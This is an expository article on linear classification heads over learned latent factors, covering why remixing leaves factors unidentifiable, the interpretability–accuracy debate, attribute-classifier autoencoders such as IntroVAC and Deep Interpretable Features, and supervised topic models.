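# Linear classification heads on learned representations: keeping latent factors meaningful

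## What a linear head is and what it leaves undetermined

A linear classification head is the last stage of a neural network classifier, and all it does is add up weighted numbers. The part of the network before it, the encoder, turns an input such as a photograph or a patient record into a list of numbers z = (z₁, …, zₘ), the latent factors. They are latent because the data do not contain them: the encoder computes them, and what each one responds to is a result of training. The head then gives every class k a score, the class's logit:

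ℓₖ = wₖ·z + bₖ = wₖ₁z₁ + wₖ₂z₂ + … + wₖₘzₘ + bₖ

The weights wₖⱼ and the constant bₖ are the same for every input, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The product wₖⱼzⱼ is the contribution of factor j to class k, and the logit is exactly the sum of these contributions and the constant. Researchers in several fields have therefore built classifiers of this form, hoping that a person could read off which factors drove a decision. For example, a bird classifier might have a "hooked beak" factor with value 0.9 and a "webbed feet" factor with value 0.1. If the class "hawk" has weights 3 and −2 for these factors and a constant of −0.5, the beak contributes 2.7, the feet contribute −0.2, and the logit is 2.0.

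Most classifiers turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so only differences between logits matter. Lee and Kondor (2026) point out in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that adding the same vector to the weights of every class therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, adding 5 to every bird's beak weight raises the beak's contribution to "hawk" from 2.7 to 7.2 without changing the classifier's output. The difference between the beak's contributions to "hawk" and "duck" also stays the same, so contributions to a difference between two classes are safer to interpret than contributions to a single class.

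A head with more than one layer allows no such split. The smallest example has one hidden unit with the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose its logit is max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1). When both factors are 1, the logit is 1. Setting either factor to zero lowers the logit to 0, so each seems to account for the whole logit, and the two effects sum to 2. But if z₂ is already zero, setting z₁ to zero changes nothing. The effect of z₁ therefore depends on z₂, and giving it a single number requires first choosing a value for z₂.

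### Why linearity does not give the factors a meaning

Linear heads are common. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe the whole job of a deep classifier as producing a final representation that a linear classifier can use. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, write any such network as f(x) = Wφ(x), an encoder φ followed by a matrix W, and note that plain multilayer networks, convolutional networks and transformers all share this last step. In a transformer that produces text, W maps the final hidden state to a score for each word or word piece. So an ordinary photo classifier such as ResNet-50, whose last block has 2,048 channels, already splits each decision exactly into 2,048 contributions, but these explain little unless we know what each channel represents.

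Nor does training on class labels push towards factors that stand for anything, and the proof takes one line. Stack the weights of all classes into a matrix W, and let A be any invertible matrix, that is, any linear remixing of the factors that one can undo. Then

Wz = W(A⁻¹A)z = (WA⁻¹)(Az).

If the encoder outputs Az instead of z and the head uses weights WA⁻¹ instead of W, the logits are the same for every input. The two models therefore make the same predictions and have the same classification loss on every data set, so no amount of labelled data can distinguish them.

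For example, suppose z = (2, 1) and one class has weights w = (1, −1) and no constant, so its logit is 2 − 1 = 1. The matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] replaces z₁ with z₁ + z₂ and keeps z₂. The factors become (3, 1), the weights become (1, −2), and the logit is still 3 − 2 = 1. If instead A = [[1, −1], [0, 1]], which replaces z₁ with z₁ − z₂, the factors become (1, 1), the weights become (1, 0), and the logit is again 1.

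| Remixing | Factors | Weights | Contributions | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 and −1 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₂ in place of z₁ | (3, 1) | (1, −2) | 3 and −2 | 1 |
| z₁ − z₂ in place of z₁ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 |

The factor z₂ has the same value and meaning in every row, yet it contributes −1, −2 or nothing, depending on the row. Even if z₂ detected webbed feet perfectly, a reader of the bottom row would conclude that webbed feet played no part in the decision. A factor's contribution depends on what the other factors are, so knowing what one factor means is not enough to interpret its contribution when the others are unnamed.

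Lee and Kondor prove that this remixing is the only freedom if two heads without constants give identical logits on every input, the factor vectors span the m-dimensional space, and both weight matrices have rank m. Exactly one invertible A then connects the two models, and the head compensates as in the identity above. Constants in the head add the freedom to shift each factor by a fixed amount. The rank condition requires at least as many classes as factors, so the example above, with one logit and two factors, fails it. That example leaves more freedom because the logit depends only on the difference between z₁ and z₂, so an encoder may add the same quantity to both, even one that varies from input to input.

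The usual penalty on the sum of squared weights does not help much either. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) notes that when A is a rotation or reflection, it preserves lengths, angles and the sum of squared entries of a matrix. The penalty is therefore the same before and after A is applied, so it cannot single out one set of axes.

### Whether training finds meaningful factors anyway

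Training could still produce readable coordinates for reasons outside the identity, and researchers have disagreed about whether it does. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated a single unit with those that scored highest along a random direction, which is a random mixture of units. Both sets looked equally coherent to them, on handwritten digits and on photographs, and they concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in its individual units.

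Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement by eye with a count. They trained AlexNet, an image network, to recognise scenes, then compared the regions where each of the 256 units in its fifth convolutional layer fired most strongly with hand-drawn outlines of 1,197 visual concepts. A unit counted as a detector if the overlap of the two regions, divided by their union, exceeded 4 per cent. When they rotated the layer at random, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, although the layer kept exactly the same discriminative power, since the next layer can undo the rotation. AlexNet's own axes did therefore match the concepts better than random axes, but its accuracy did not depend on that match.

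The activation function seems to be a large part of the reason. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which remixings before an activation function have an equivalent remixing after it. With ReLU, the remixing can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number, whereas any invertible matrix works without an activation function. They also repeated the rotation test on ResNet-50, and the number of interpretable units fell as before. It did not fall in a version without the final ReLU of each block, though that version had far fewer interpretable units to begin with.

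This is only mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to read single factors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how small networks pack many features into few units, says that such axes encourage features to line up with units, but that features often do not. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) trained the same network from different random starting points and found that the runs did not converge on one set of axes, even in wide networks. The 4 per cent threshold is also low, yet *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in ResNet, the best performer in the dissection study, only a small fraction of units meets it, while up to 37 units match the single concept "airplane". A match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit for that concept.

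### Constraints that narrow the choice

Designers who want factors with a meaning therefore add something to the linear head. Five additions recur:

- Labels on the factors make remixing costly, because a factor that must match a person's annotation of "hooked beak" cannot also absorb "webbed feet" for free (though it can still carry some extra information about the class, a problem known as leakage).
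- Reconstruction, the demand that a second network rebuild the input from the factors, forces them to describe more than the class, but it fixes the axes only if that second network has a restricted form, since an unrestricted one can undo A in its first layer.
- Sparsity, a limit on the number of non-zero weights, favours some axes over others because a remixing usually turns zeros into non-zeros.
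- Non-negativity keeps factors or weights from cancelling one another and rules out most rotations.
- Fixed weights, which the designer sets by hand and training never touches, block the compensation in the head on which the whole identity relies.

None of these constraints is a guarantee on its own. The bottom row of the table has the sparsest weights but the least natural factor. More generally, if a classifier has at least as many factors as classes and no class's weights are a linear combination of the others', some remixing turns the first factors, one per class, into the logits. Each class then has a single non-zero weight, so the only factor explaining "hawk" is the "hawk" logit. Non-negativity is also insufficient. The matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] maps non-negative factors to non-negative factors, so an encoder flexible enough to learn either version can satisfy the constraint with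 both. Identifiability proofs establish when training can reach only the true factors, up to a stated class of transformations. They rely on combining such constraints with assumptions about the data.

### Heads trained with the encoder, and probes fitted afterwards

A constraint on the head can shape the factors only if the encoder and head train together. Joint training passes the classification error back through the head's weights to the encoder, which changes until a weighted sum of its factors is enough for classification. *IntroVAC* (Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto, 2020) describes this effect in a model of face images that trains an encoder, a decoder that rebuilds the image and a linear classifier for an attribute such as glasses with one shared loss. During training, the classifier pushes the encodings of faces with glasses one way along its weight vector and those of faces without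 glasses the opposite way.

A linear probe has the same formula as a linear head, but it is used to measure a layer's features, not to make the network's decision. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the term, fit a linear classifier to the features of a trained layer and block the error from flowing back, so the network doesn't change. In ResNet-50 they placed a probe after each block, and the share of images the probe misclassified fell from 94 per cent after the earliest block to 31 per cent after the last. A probe shows what a weighted sum could extract from a layer, but not whether the network extracts it, because the network's own decision doesn't pass through the probe.

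A network's own head and a newly fitted probe can differ even when they use the same factors. Chou and colleagues fitted new probes to the factors that a network's own head was using and took the gap in accuracy as a sign that the head was badly calibrated. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does well on new examples only much later. They found that the network's own head was biased towards the training examples before the late improvement. A list of contributions calculated from the probe would then describe the probe rather than the network's own head.

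Because of the invertible-map identity, remixing does not affect linear probes, which Lee and Kondor count as an advantage. If a property is linearly readable from z, it is also linearly readable from Az, with the same score for every input. This invariance suits a test of whether information is present, but it is the main problem for someone who wants to list the contributions of individual factors.

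### The dispute over the price of interpretability

Constraints might reduce accuracy, and many people who build classifiers assume they do. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) reports that many practitioners are reluctant to give up the accuracy of a black box (a model too complicated for a person to follow) and prefer to explain it afterward. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes particle physicists who expect a trade-off between performance and interpretability "generically" with neural networks.

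In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls the supposedly necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She criticises a widely copied chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units. She gives three cases as evidence against the trade-off. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict re-arrest, takes more than 130 inputs, but on data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates. In a 2018 contest on credit default, the organisers asked for a black box plus an explanation, and an interpretable model did just as well. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms'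 performance differed by at most 1 per cent, and the larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and fixing them.

Rudin conjectures that accurate and readable models exist so often because many quite different models can fit finite data almost equally well. The models whose accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the best form the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a function that some simple model approximates closely. Rudin qualifies the argument with "if this theory holds" and grants that finding the simple model may be hard and may take both computation and expertise.

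Her claim is also narrower than its slogan, because it is strongest for structured data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. For images, she relies on early results with networks that compare parts of a picture to stored examples. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey she co-wrote, still finds no evidence of a general trade-off but reports that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, especially in very small models.

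Results since then are mixed, and the differences are small. *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network for tabular data that takes its readable factors from a sparse autoencoder, matched the black boxes in its main comparison on two data sets and fell slightly below two tree-based methods on another. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for a model that adds up one smooth curve per input. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The study presents this as some evidence against Rudin's view but doesn't claim to settle the question. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the existence of the trade-off contentious and notes that the debate continues partly because interpretability has no agreed measure.

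For linear heads, the invertible-map identity implies that all the pairs (WA⁻¹, Az) have identical accuracy and so belong to the same Rashomon set. If one of them has readable factors, choosing it loses no accuracy. A constraint lowers the best achievable accuracy only when it excludes the function itself as well as the unwanted coordinates. This happens if the named factors leave out something on which the class depends, or if a cap of five weights per class forces the head to ignore useful factors. A constraint can also make training harder, so that the optimiser fails to find a good model that exists. Neither loss follows from linearity, and either can be measured by retraining the same network without the constraint.

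## Autoencoders trained with a linear attribute classifier

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained to reconstruct their input. The encoder turns an image x into a short vector of latent factors z, the decoder turns z back into an image x̂, and training reduces the difference between x and x̂. Since z has far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, the factors have to capture what varies from one image to the next. A plain autoencoder doesn't constrain the space between the codes of two images, so the decoder may produce nonsense there. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder instead outputs a mean and a variance for each factor, and the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution. A second loss term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalizes distributions that are far from a standard normal. As a result, nearby codes decode to similar images, and a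 new sample from the standard normal usually decodes to a plausible new image.

A single factor in such a model may not mean anything to a person. One popular remedy is to train the model to make its factors more statistically independent, in the hope that each will match one human concept. In *Learning Semantically Meaningful Embeddings Using Linear Constraints* (2019), Lin, Yang and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to work because human concepts are correlated. In a face model with independent factors, for example, the factors for background brightness, hair colour and hair length were all strongly associated with gender.

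They therefore added labels. A linear head predicts each attribute from the factors, and the encoder, decoder and head train together on one sum of errors:

L = |x − x̂|² + L₁ + L₂ + … + L_d

The first term is the reconstruction error, and there is one further term for each of the d attributes. For a continuous attribute such as age, Lᵢ is the squared difference between the true and the predicted value. For a discrete attribute such as emotion, it is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the correct category. (The printed sum leaves out the KL term, although the model uses a VAE.)

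In these autoencoders, an attribute corresponds to a direction in the latent space rather than to a single factor, because the encoder can still mix its factors if the classifier and the decoder compensate.

### Generating an image by inverting the head

For continuous attributes the head computes

Wz + b = a,

where W has one row per attribute and one column per factor. To draw an image with requested attributes, Lin and colleagues solve this equation for z and pass the result to the decoder:

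z = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(a − b)

Multiplying both sides of Wz = a − b by Wᵀ, and then by the inverse of WᵀW, gives the formula z = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(a − b). A closed formula would be convenient, because earlier models needed a separately trained network to get from attributes to a code. The paper calls the mapping "fully invertible".

That is true only when WᵀW has an inverse. The columns of W must then be linearly independent, which requires at least as many independent attributes as latent factors. With one attribute and two factors, where a = z₁ + z₂, WᵀW = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] has no inverse, and the codes (1, 0), (0, 1), (5, −4) and infinitely many others all give a = 1. A different formula, z = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(a − b), picks the shortest of these codes, which is also the most probable under the VAE's standard normal distribution.

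When there are more attributes than factors, the formula still returns a code, but that code usually doesn't produce the requested attributes. Suppose two factors determine three attributes, z₁, z₂ and z₁ + z₂, and a user requests (1, 1, 0). No code satisfies all three equations, so the formula returns the least-squares solution z = (⅓, ⅓), whose attributes are (⅓, ⅓, ⅔).

The inverse is exact for every request only when there are as many independent attributes as factors. Each request then has exactly one code and therefore one image, so a user who asks twice for a smiling woman aged 40 gets the same face both times.

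Discrete attributes bring further trouble. The head turns its K logits into probabilities r₁, …, r_K with the softmax function. Lin and colleagues divide each probability by the last one and take logarithms, which removes the softmax and leaves linear equations:

(wₖ − w_K)·z + (bₖ − b_K) = ln(rₖ / r_K), for k = 1, …, K − 1

The experiments use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the only attribute is the digit. Ten classes give nine equations, so the formula works with at most nine latent factors. The paper doesn't report how many factors the model had.

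The requests also contain zeros, which have no logarithm. The paper shows 18 requested probability distributions with the image generated for each. All 18 contain at least one zero, and in 12 of them the last probability, by which the method divides, is zero. Since the images exist, the software presumably replaced the zeros with some small number, and the choice of number affects the code. If the request is for the digit 1 with certainty, replacing each zero with 0.001 makes the right-hand side for that digit ln(1/0.001) ≈ 6.9 and the other eight 0. Using 0.000001 instead raises the 6.9 to 13.8 and moves the code roughly twice as far from the centre of the latent space. Requests concentrated on one digit gave recognisable digits, and requests spread over several gave shapes in between, but Lin and colleagues did not measure how well the images matched the requests.

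Maggipinto and colleagues avoid the inverse in IntroVAC, their jointly trained model of face images. They start from the code of a real photograph and move it along the classifier's weight vector w:

z′ = z ± δ w/‖w‖

‖w‖ is the length of w and δ is the size of the step. Because w is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, a step along w is the shortest route across that boundary, and it changes the logit by exactly δ‖w‖ from any starting point. Maggipinto and colleagues used a step of 3 to add glasses and 4 to add facial hair. The step changes each of the 256 latent factors in proportion to its weight, so the attribute again corresponds to a direction rather than a single factor. They chose this deliberately and left the encoder free to organise the information as it could.

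The edited faces keep most of their other features, though the method doesn't guarantee this. When the step added facial hair to photographs of women, the faces also took on male traits. Facial hair and gender are so strongly correlated in the training photographs that a classifier for facial hair can use any male trait as evidence. The direction labeled "facial hair" therefore also represents the traits that come with it.

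IntroVAC can also generate a face from a label alone. A single attribute gives one equation in 256 unknowns, so the formula of Lin and colleagues would fail. Maggipinto and colleagues instead draw codes at random, favouring those that the classifier assigns to the requested label and that are likely under the standard normal distribution. They use Langevin sampling, which starts from a random code and takes 5,000 small, noisy steps toward more probable codes, and then discard any code that the classifier still puts in the wrong class. For the label "glasses", different runs produce different people with glasses, whereas an exact inverse would produce only one.

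### Joint training and accuracy

To test whether joint training matters, Lin and colleagues compared it with training the autoencoder first and fitting the linear classifier afterwards. They measured accuracy on 10,000 held-out MNIST digits:

| Training | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 39.1% | 76.5% |
| Joint | 70.1% | 79.1% |

For the plain autoencoder, joint training added 31 percentage points. This is good evidence that the classification error reshapes the factors, because the head has the same form in both rows. The VAE gained only 2.6 points, which may be partly due to chance, since the paper gives no spread over repeated runs. Joint training also lowered the VAE's reconstruction error, which is surprising because one might expect classification to compete with reconstruction.

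All four accuracies are low for MNIST, and even the best model gets about one digit in five wrong. Joy, Schmon and colleagues (2020), in *Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs*, reached 98.8 per cent on the same data set with a classifier on an autoencoder's factors, though theirs did not have to be linear. The difference could come from short training or from a very small latent space, which the inversion formula would require. The linear head is a less likely cause, since most accurate image classifiers end in one. But Lin and colleagues trained no model with a more flexible head, so their table shows the gain from joint training but not any loss from the linear head. The low accuracy also leaves little reason to trust the explanations, because a list of contributions from the joint model would describe a classifier that has failed to learn an easy task.

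### Separating two classes, then fitting a sparse head

*Robust Deep Interpretable Features for Binary Image Classification*, by Hu and Sejdinovic, provides a comparison with an ordinary classifier. Its method, Deep Interpretable Features, has two stages. First, a VAE is trained with an extra objective that pulls the codes of two classes apart. Then a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier for two classes, is trained on the finished codes. Under the earlier distinction between heads and probes, this classifier is a probe, but the encoder it is applied to has already been trained to separate the classes.

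The extra objective comes from a statistical test of whether two samples have the same distribution. At each training step the method takes a batch of codes from each class and picks some of these codes as reference points, or prototypes. It computes the similarity of every code to every prototype, averages the similarities within each class, and subtracts one class's averages from the other's. This gives a vector h with one entry per prototype. The objective is

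Λ = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) · hᵀ(S + γI)⁻¹h,

where n₁ and n₂ are the batch sizes, S is the covariance of the similarities within the classes, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse stable. Training makes Λ as large as possible alongside the usual VAE losses. With one prototype and γ near zero, Λ is the squared gap between the class averages, divided by the variance within the classes and scaled by the batch sizes. For example, two batches of 10 codes with averages 2 apart and a variance of 1 give Λ = 5 × 4 / 1 = 20. Reducing the variance to 0.25 raises Λ to 80. So the encoder can improve the objective by moving the classes apart or by making each one more compact. To stop the codes from running off to infinity, the method limits each factor to a fixed range from −C to C.

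Hu and Sejdinovic measure similarity with a dot product because they want classes that a linear head can separate. Dot products stay the same when all the codes and prototypes rotate together, so Λ cannot favour one set of axes, a side effect they don't discuss. Any alignment between single factors and visible features must come from something else, such as the limits on each factor or the VAE's separate variance for each factor.

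The logistic regression then selects factors using an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. Unlike a penalty on squared weights, the L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and more of them as λ grows. The encoder has already finished training, so the penalty only affects which factors the classifier uses and cannot improve the factors themselves.

Hu and Sejdinovic tested the method on three pairs of classes: women and men in CelebHQ (30,000 celebrity photographs); the digits 3 and 8 in MNIST; and chest X-rays of healthy people and COVID-19 patients. They compared it with the same VAE without the separation objective. As an ablation, they replaced the objective with a logistic loss whose weights were all fixed at one, so that only the encoder could learn. The last column gives results for a convolutional network with the same architecture as the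 encoder, trained directly on the images. All figures are AUCs averaged over five runs.

| Data | Training of the encoder | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebHQ | separation objective | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| | no extra objective | 0.948 | 0.920 | 0.744 | |
| | fixed weights | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.769 | |
| MNIST | separation objective | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.939 | 0.994 |
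| | no extra objective | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.917 | |
| | fixed weights | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.909 | |
| X-rays | separation objective | 0.995 | 0.979 | 0.952 | 0.983 |
| | no extra objective | 0.977 | 0.968 | 0.888 | |
| | fixed weights | 0.874 | 0.916 | 0.937 | |

Without a penalty, the method beat the convolutional network on faces and came within 0.002 of it on digits. This is limited evidence for linear heads, because an ordinary convolutional classifier also ends in a linear layer, and the two models differ mainly in how their encoders were trained. The result does suggest that reconstructing images and separating the classes need not reduce accuracy, at least with only two classes.

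With the strongest penalty, λ = 0.1, the method still matched the network on faces but fell behind it by 0.055 on digits and 0.031 on X-rays.

On faces, the two comparison encoders lost far more under the strongest penalty. For the encoder with fixed weights, this may be due to its design. When every weight is one, the encoder can spread the evidence about the class over all factors, so a head limited to a few of them misses most of it. On X-rays, however, the same encoder improved as the penalty grew, which contradicts this explanation. Perhaps the unpenalised head overfitted the small X-ray training set.

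Equal penalties did not produce equally sparse heads either. Hu and Sejdinovic count a weight as active if it is at least a tenth of the largest one. On faces at λ = 0.1, 9.4 per cent of the weights were active with the separation objective and 2.7 per cent without it. On X-rays the shares were 10.0 and 2.3 per cent, although the 10.0 per cent figure varied widely between runs. They take the larger share as a sign of more meaningful features. But a head that uses more factors should also classify better, so part of the advantage on faces and X-rays may come from a less sparse head. The digits are a fairer test, because the method had the highest AUC there with fewer active weights than the other methods, 29.2 per cent against 37.5 and 43.8.

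The X-ray results deserve little weight. The data set has 1,602 images from healthy patients and 434 from COVID-19 patients, and the test set was a tenth of it, so it had only about 43 COVID-19 images. If one of those dropped from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUC would fall by about 0.023, more than the 0.012 gap between the method and the convolutional network. Hu and Sejdinovic say that these results are only an illustration and support no medical conclusion. The separation objective also made the VAE a worse model of the X-rays, lowering its estimated log-likelihood from −762 to −930, though it improved the log-likelihood on faces.

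To see what the factors meant, they varied each of the three with the largest weights from −C to C and looked at the decoded images. With the separation objective, single factors seemed to control facial hair, the width of a digit, and grey matter in the lungs outside the heart. They found the lung feature consistent with medical reports on COVID-19. In the comparison models, one factor tended to change several features at once. They judged the factors' meanings by eye and didn't check them against annotations, so the AUCs are much firmer evidence than the feature names.

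### One latent factor for each label

Joy and colleagues remove the freedom to mix factors by giving every label a factor of its own. For CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, their model has 45 latent factors. Eighteen belong to labels such as "smiling", "pale skin" and "wearing necktie", and the other 27 carry whatever else the decoder needs. The matrix of the linear head is diagonal, so the logit for label i is

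ℓᵢ = wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ.

Remixing the 18 factors would make some off-diagonal weights non-zero, which the design rules out. Only the scale and offset of each factor remain free.

But this also makes the head's explanation trivial. Rearranging the equation gives zᵢ = (ℓᵢ − bᵢ)/wᵢ, so the factor is the label's logit, shifted and rescaled. The head's only explanation for predicting "smiling" is that the "smiling" factor is high. To learn more, a person has to change the factor and look at the image the decoder produces.

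Joy and colleagues chose a continuous factor because a label leaves out most of what it refers to. An older design, M2, stores the label itself in the code as a yes or no. This value cannot record how someone smiles, so those details end up among the other factors. A continuous factor can vary while the label stays the same, for instance from a slight smile to a broad one. The model also learns a normal distribution over the matching factor for each value of a label. It generates a smiling face by sampling from the distribution for "smiling", so it can produce many different smiles without inverting the classifier.

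With this extra content, a factor can also represent more than the labeled attribute. The necktie factor controlled whether the person wore a shirt or had a bare neck, and different draws of the smile factor changed the jaw line as well as the mouth. Joy and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to capture everything that goes with a label, but it is a flaw for someone who reads the factor as "necktie" and nothing else.

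The restriction did not lower accuracy relative to other autoencoders. With every training image labelled, the model classified the 18 face attributes with 90.0 per cent accuracy, against 89.3 for M2. With only 0.4 per cent of the images labelled, the model reached 83.2 per cent and M2 79.4. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with five labelled findings, the model reached 82.6 per cent with full labels and M2 77.4. The comparison did not include an ordinary classifier without a decoder, so the restriction's effect on accuracy relative to an unconstrained network remains unknown.

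Joy and colleagues tested the meaning of the factors with numbers as well as pictures. They combined the label factors from one face with the remaining factors from another, decoded the result, and used a separately trained classifier to check whether the labelled attributes had survived. Ideally, the classifier's log-probabilities would not change. On faces with full labels, they changed by 0.758 on average, compared with 1.143 for M2. If these are natural logarithms, a change of 0.758 is a factor of about two in probability. The label factors therefore carry more of the attribute information than M2's do, but some of it is still in the other 27 factors or is lost in decoding.

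The model was much worse at generating faces from labels than the sample pictures suggest. The independent classifier agreed with the given labels only 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for M2 and about 50 per cent for guessing. This may be partly because the draws cluster around an average value for each label, which Joy and colleagues say makes the edits subtle. Moving a factor further by hand has a more visible effect. On MNIST, where they did not require a separate factor for each label, the agreement was 97.3 per cent.

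### Later designs

More recent work has made the edit itself part of training. IntroVAC moves codes along the weight vector only after training has ended, so its loss never tests whether the edit changes the right thing. Fan, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024), in *A Pattern Language for Machine Learning Tasks*, train an editor together with a classifier under four conditions:

- The classifier reads the attribute correctly.
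- After an edit, it reads the new value.
- Setting an attribute to the value it already has leaves the image unchanged.
- Reversing an edit restores the original image.

In one version, the editor can change the code only by adding a vector determined by the requested label. Trained on faces labelled "smile" or "no smile", this version produced a continuous range of smiles. The codes of the two classes also lay further apart than in an autoencoder that was trained first and given a linear classifier afterwards, which agrees with what Lin and colleagues found on digits. The evidence is a plot and some sample images, with no accuracy figures. The four conditions also don't fully determine the edit. Fan and colleagues point out that an editor that changed a shape's colour and also turned the picture upside down could satisfy all four, because a second edit would turn the picture back.

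*Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi, 2025) uses class labels without a linear head. Its VAE gives each factor a probability of being active for a given image and is trained to use few active factors per image. An added loss penalises differences in these probabilities between pairs of images from the same class, so images of one class come to use the same factors, though with different values. This ties meaning to single factors more directly than a shared direction does. On MNIST, one factor was active for all digits and controlled stroke thickness, while another was active mainly for 4 and 9 and moved the point where their strokes cross. On clothing images, a factor shared by boots, sandals and sneakers controlled the heel. These interpretations again come from varying a factor and looking at the result.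 Because the model has no classifier, it also leaves open whether a weighted sum of such factors would classify well.

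## Topic models and brain-activity models with a logistic head

Scientists who study patient records or brain recordings often care about the latent factors as well as the predictions. They tend to choose models whose decoder is a weighted sum because, unlike a neural decoder for images, it gives each factor a readable description, such as a list of words with their probabilities or a list of brain regions and the frequencies at which they are active. A linear head on these factors connects each description to an outcome.

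### Topic models with a label

A topic model treats a document as a mixture of themes. Each theme, or topic, is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. For example, a topic about horror films might give "blood" a probability of 0.02 and "wedding" almost none. The standard version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), imagines that a random procedure produced each document. The procedure first draws topic proportions π₁, …, π_K, which are non-negative and sum to one. For every word it then picks a topic with these probabilities and a word from that topic. The probability of word v is therefore

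π₁φ₁ᵥ + π₂φ₂ᵥ + … + π_Kφ_Kᵥ,

where φₖᵥ is the probability of v under topic k. Training looks for the topics that make the observed words as probable as possible.

Blei and McAuliffe (2010), in *Supervised Topic Models*, point out that these topics may be the wrong ones for prediction. To predict a film's rating from a review, a model needs topics that separate "excellent" from "terrible", but the dominant pattern in the reviews may be genre. Their supervised LDA (sLDA) therefore includes the rating in the random procedure. After producing the words, the procedure draws the rating from a distribution centred on a weighted sum,

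η₁z̄₁ + η₂z̄₂ + … + η_Kz̄_K,

where z̄ₖ is the share of the document's words that came from topic k and ηₖ is the topic's weight. For a yes-or-no label, the head is logistic: the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the weighted sum into a probability.

Because a document's topic shares sum to one, one topic can grow only if another shrinks, so the change in the score depends on the difference between their weights. Suppose two topics have weights 2 and 1.5. Moving a tenth of a document from the second to the first raises the score by 0.1 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.05, not by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the first topic instead replaces one with weight 3, the score falls, even though the first topic's weight is positive.

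Blei and McAuliffe tested sLDA on 5,006 film reviews. In a version with 12 topics, "powerful" and "complex" belonged to a topic with a large positive weight, and "waste" and "unbearable" to one with a large negative weight. At its best number of topics, sLDA explained 43.2 per cent of the variance in held-out ratings, against 42.6 per cent for the lasso, a linear regression on the word frequencies with an L1 penalty. Blei and McAuliffe also used both methods to predict the political leaning of amendments in two sessions of the US Senate from their text. sLDA explained 27 and 23 per cent of the variance and the lasso 15 and 16 per cent, although the topics were harder to interpret. In these tests, reducing thousands of words to a few topics did not lower accuracy compared with the lasso, but the lasso is also linear, and they did not try a more flexible model.

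### Why one label barely changes the topics

sLDA maximises the joint probability of the words and the label. The logarithm of this probability has a term for every word but only one for the label. The film reviews average about 181 words, not counting very common and very rare ones. Suppose such a review has a yes-or-no label. Going from a coin flip to a certain, correct prediction adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the total. Making every word 1 per cent more probable adds 181 × ln 1.01 ≈ 1.8. Training will therefore give up a perfect prediction for a tiny improvement in describing the words.

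The same imbalance appears in the fitting procedure of Blei and McAuliffe, which estimates how likely each word is to have come from each topic. For a numerical response y, the response changes the logarithm of topic k's weight for one word by roughly

ηₖ(y − ŷ) / (Nδ),

where ŷ is the prediction from the other words, N is the number of words and δ is the variance of the response around its prediction. With ηₖ = 2, an error of 1, δ = 1 and N = 181, the change is 0.011, so the topic's weight rises by about 1 per cent. The word itself can easily be ten times as probable under one topic as under another.

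Hughes, Weiner and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models*, conclude that the solution is often indistinguishable from a topic model trained without labels. They cite a survey of clinical prediction tasks in which supervised topic models had little or no advantage over unsupervised ones. This does not always happen. A small δ strengthens the label's influence, and in Blei and McAuliffe's tests, sLDA predicted better on every data set than a regression on unsupervised topics.

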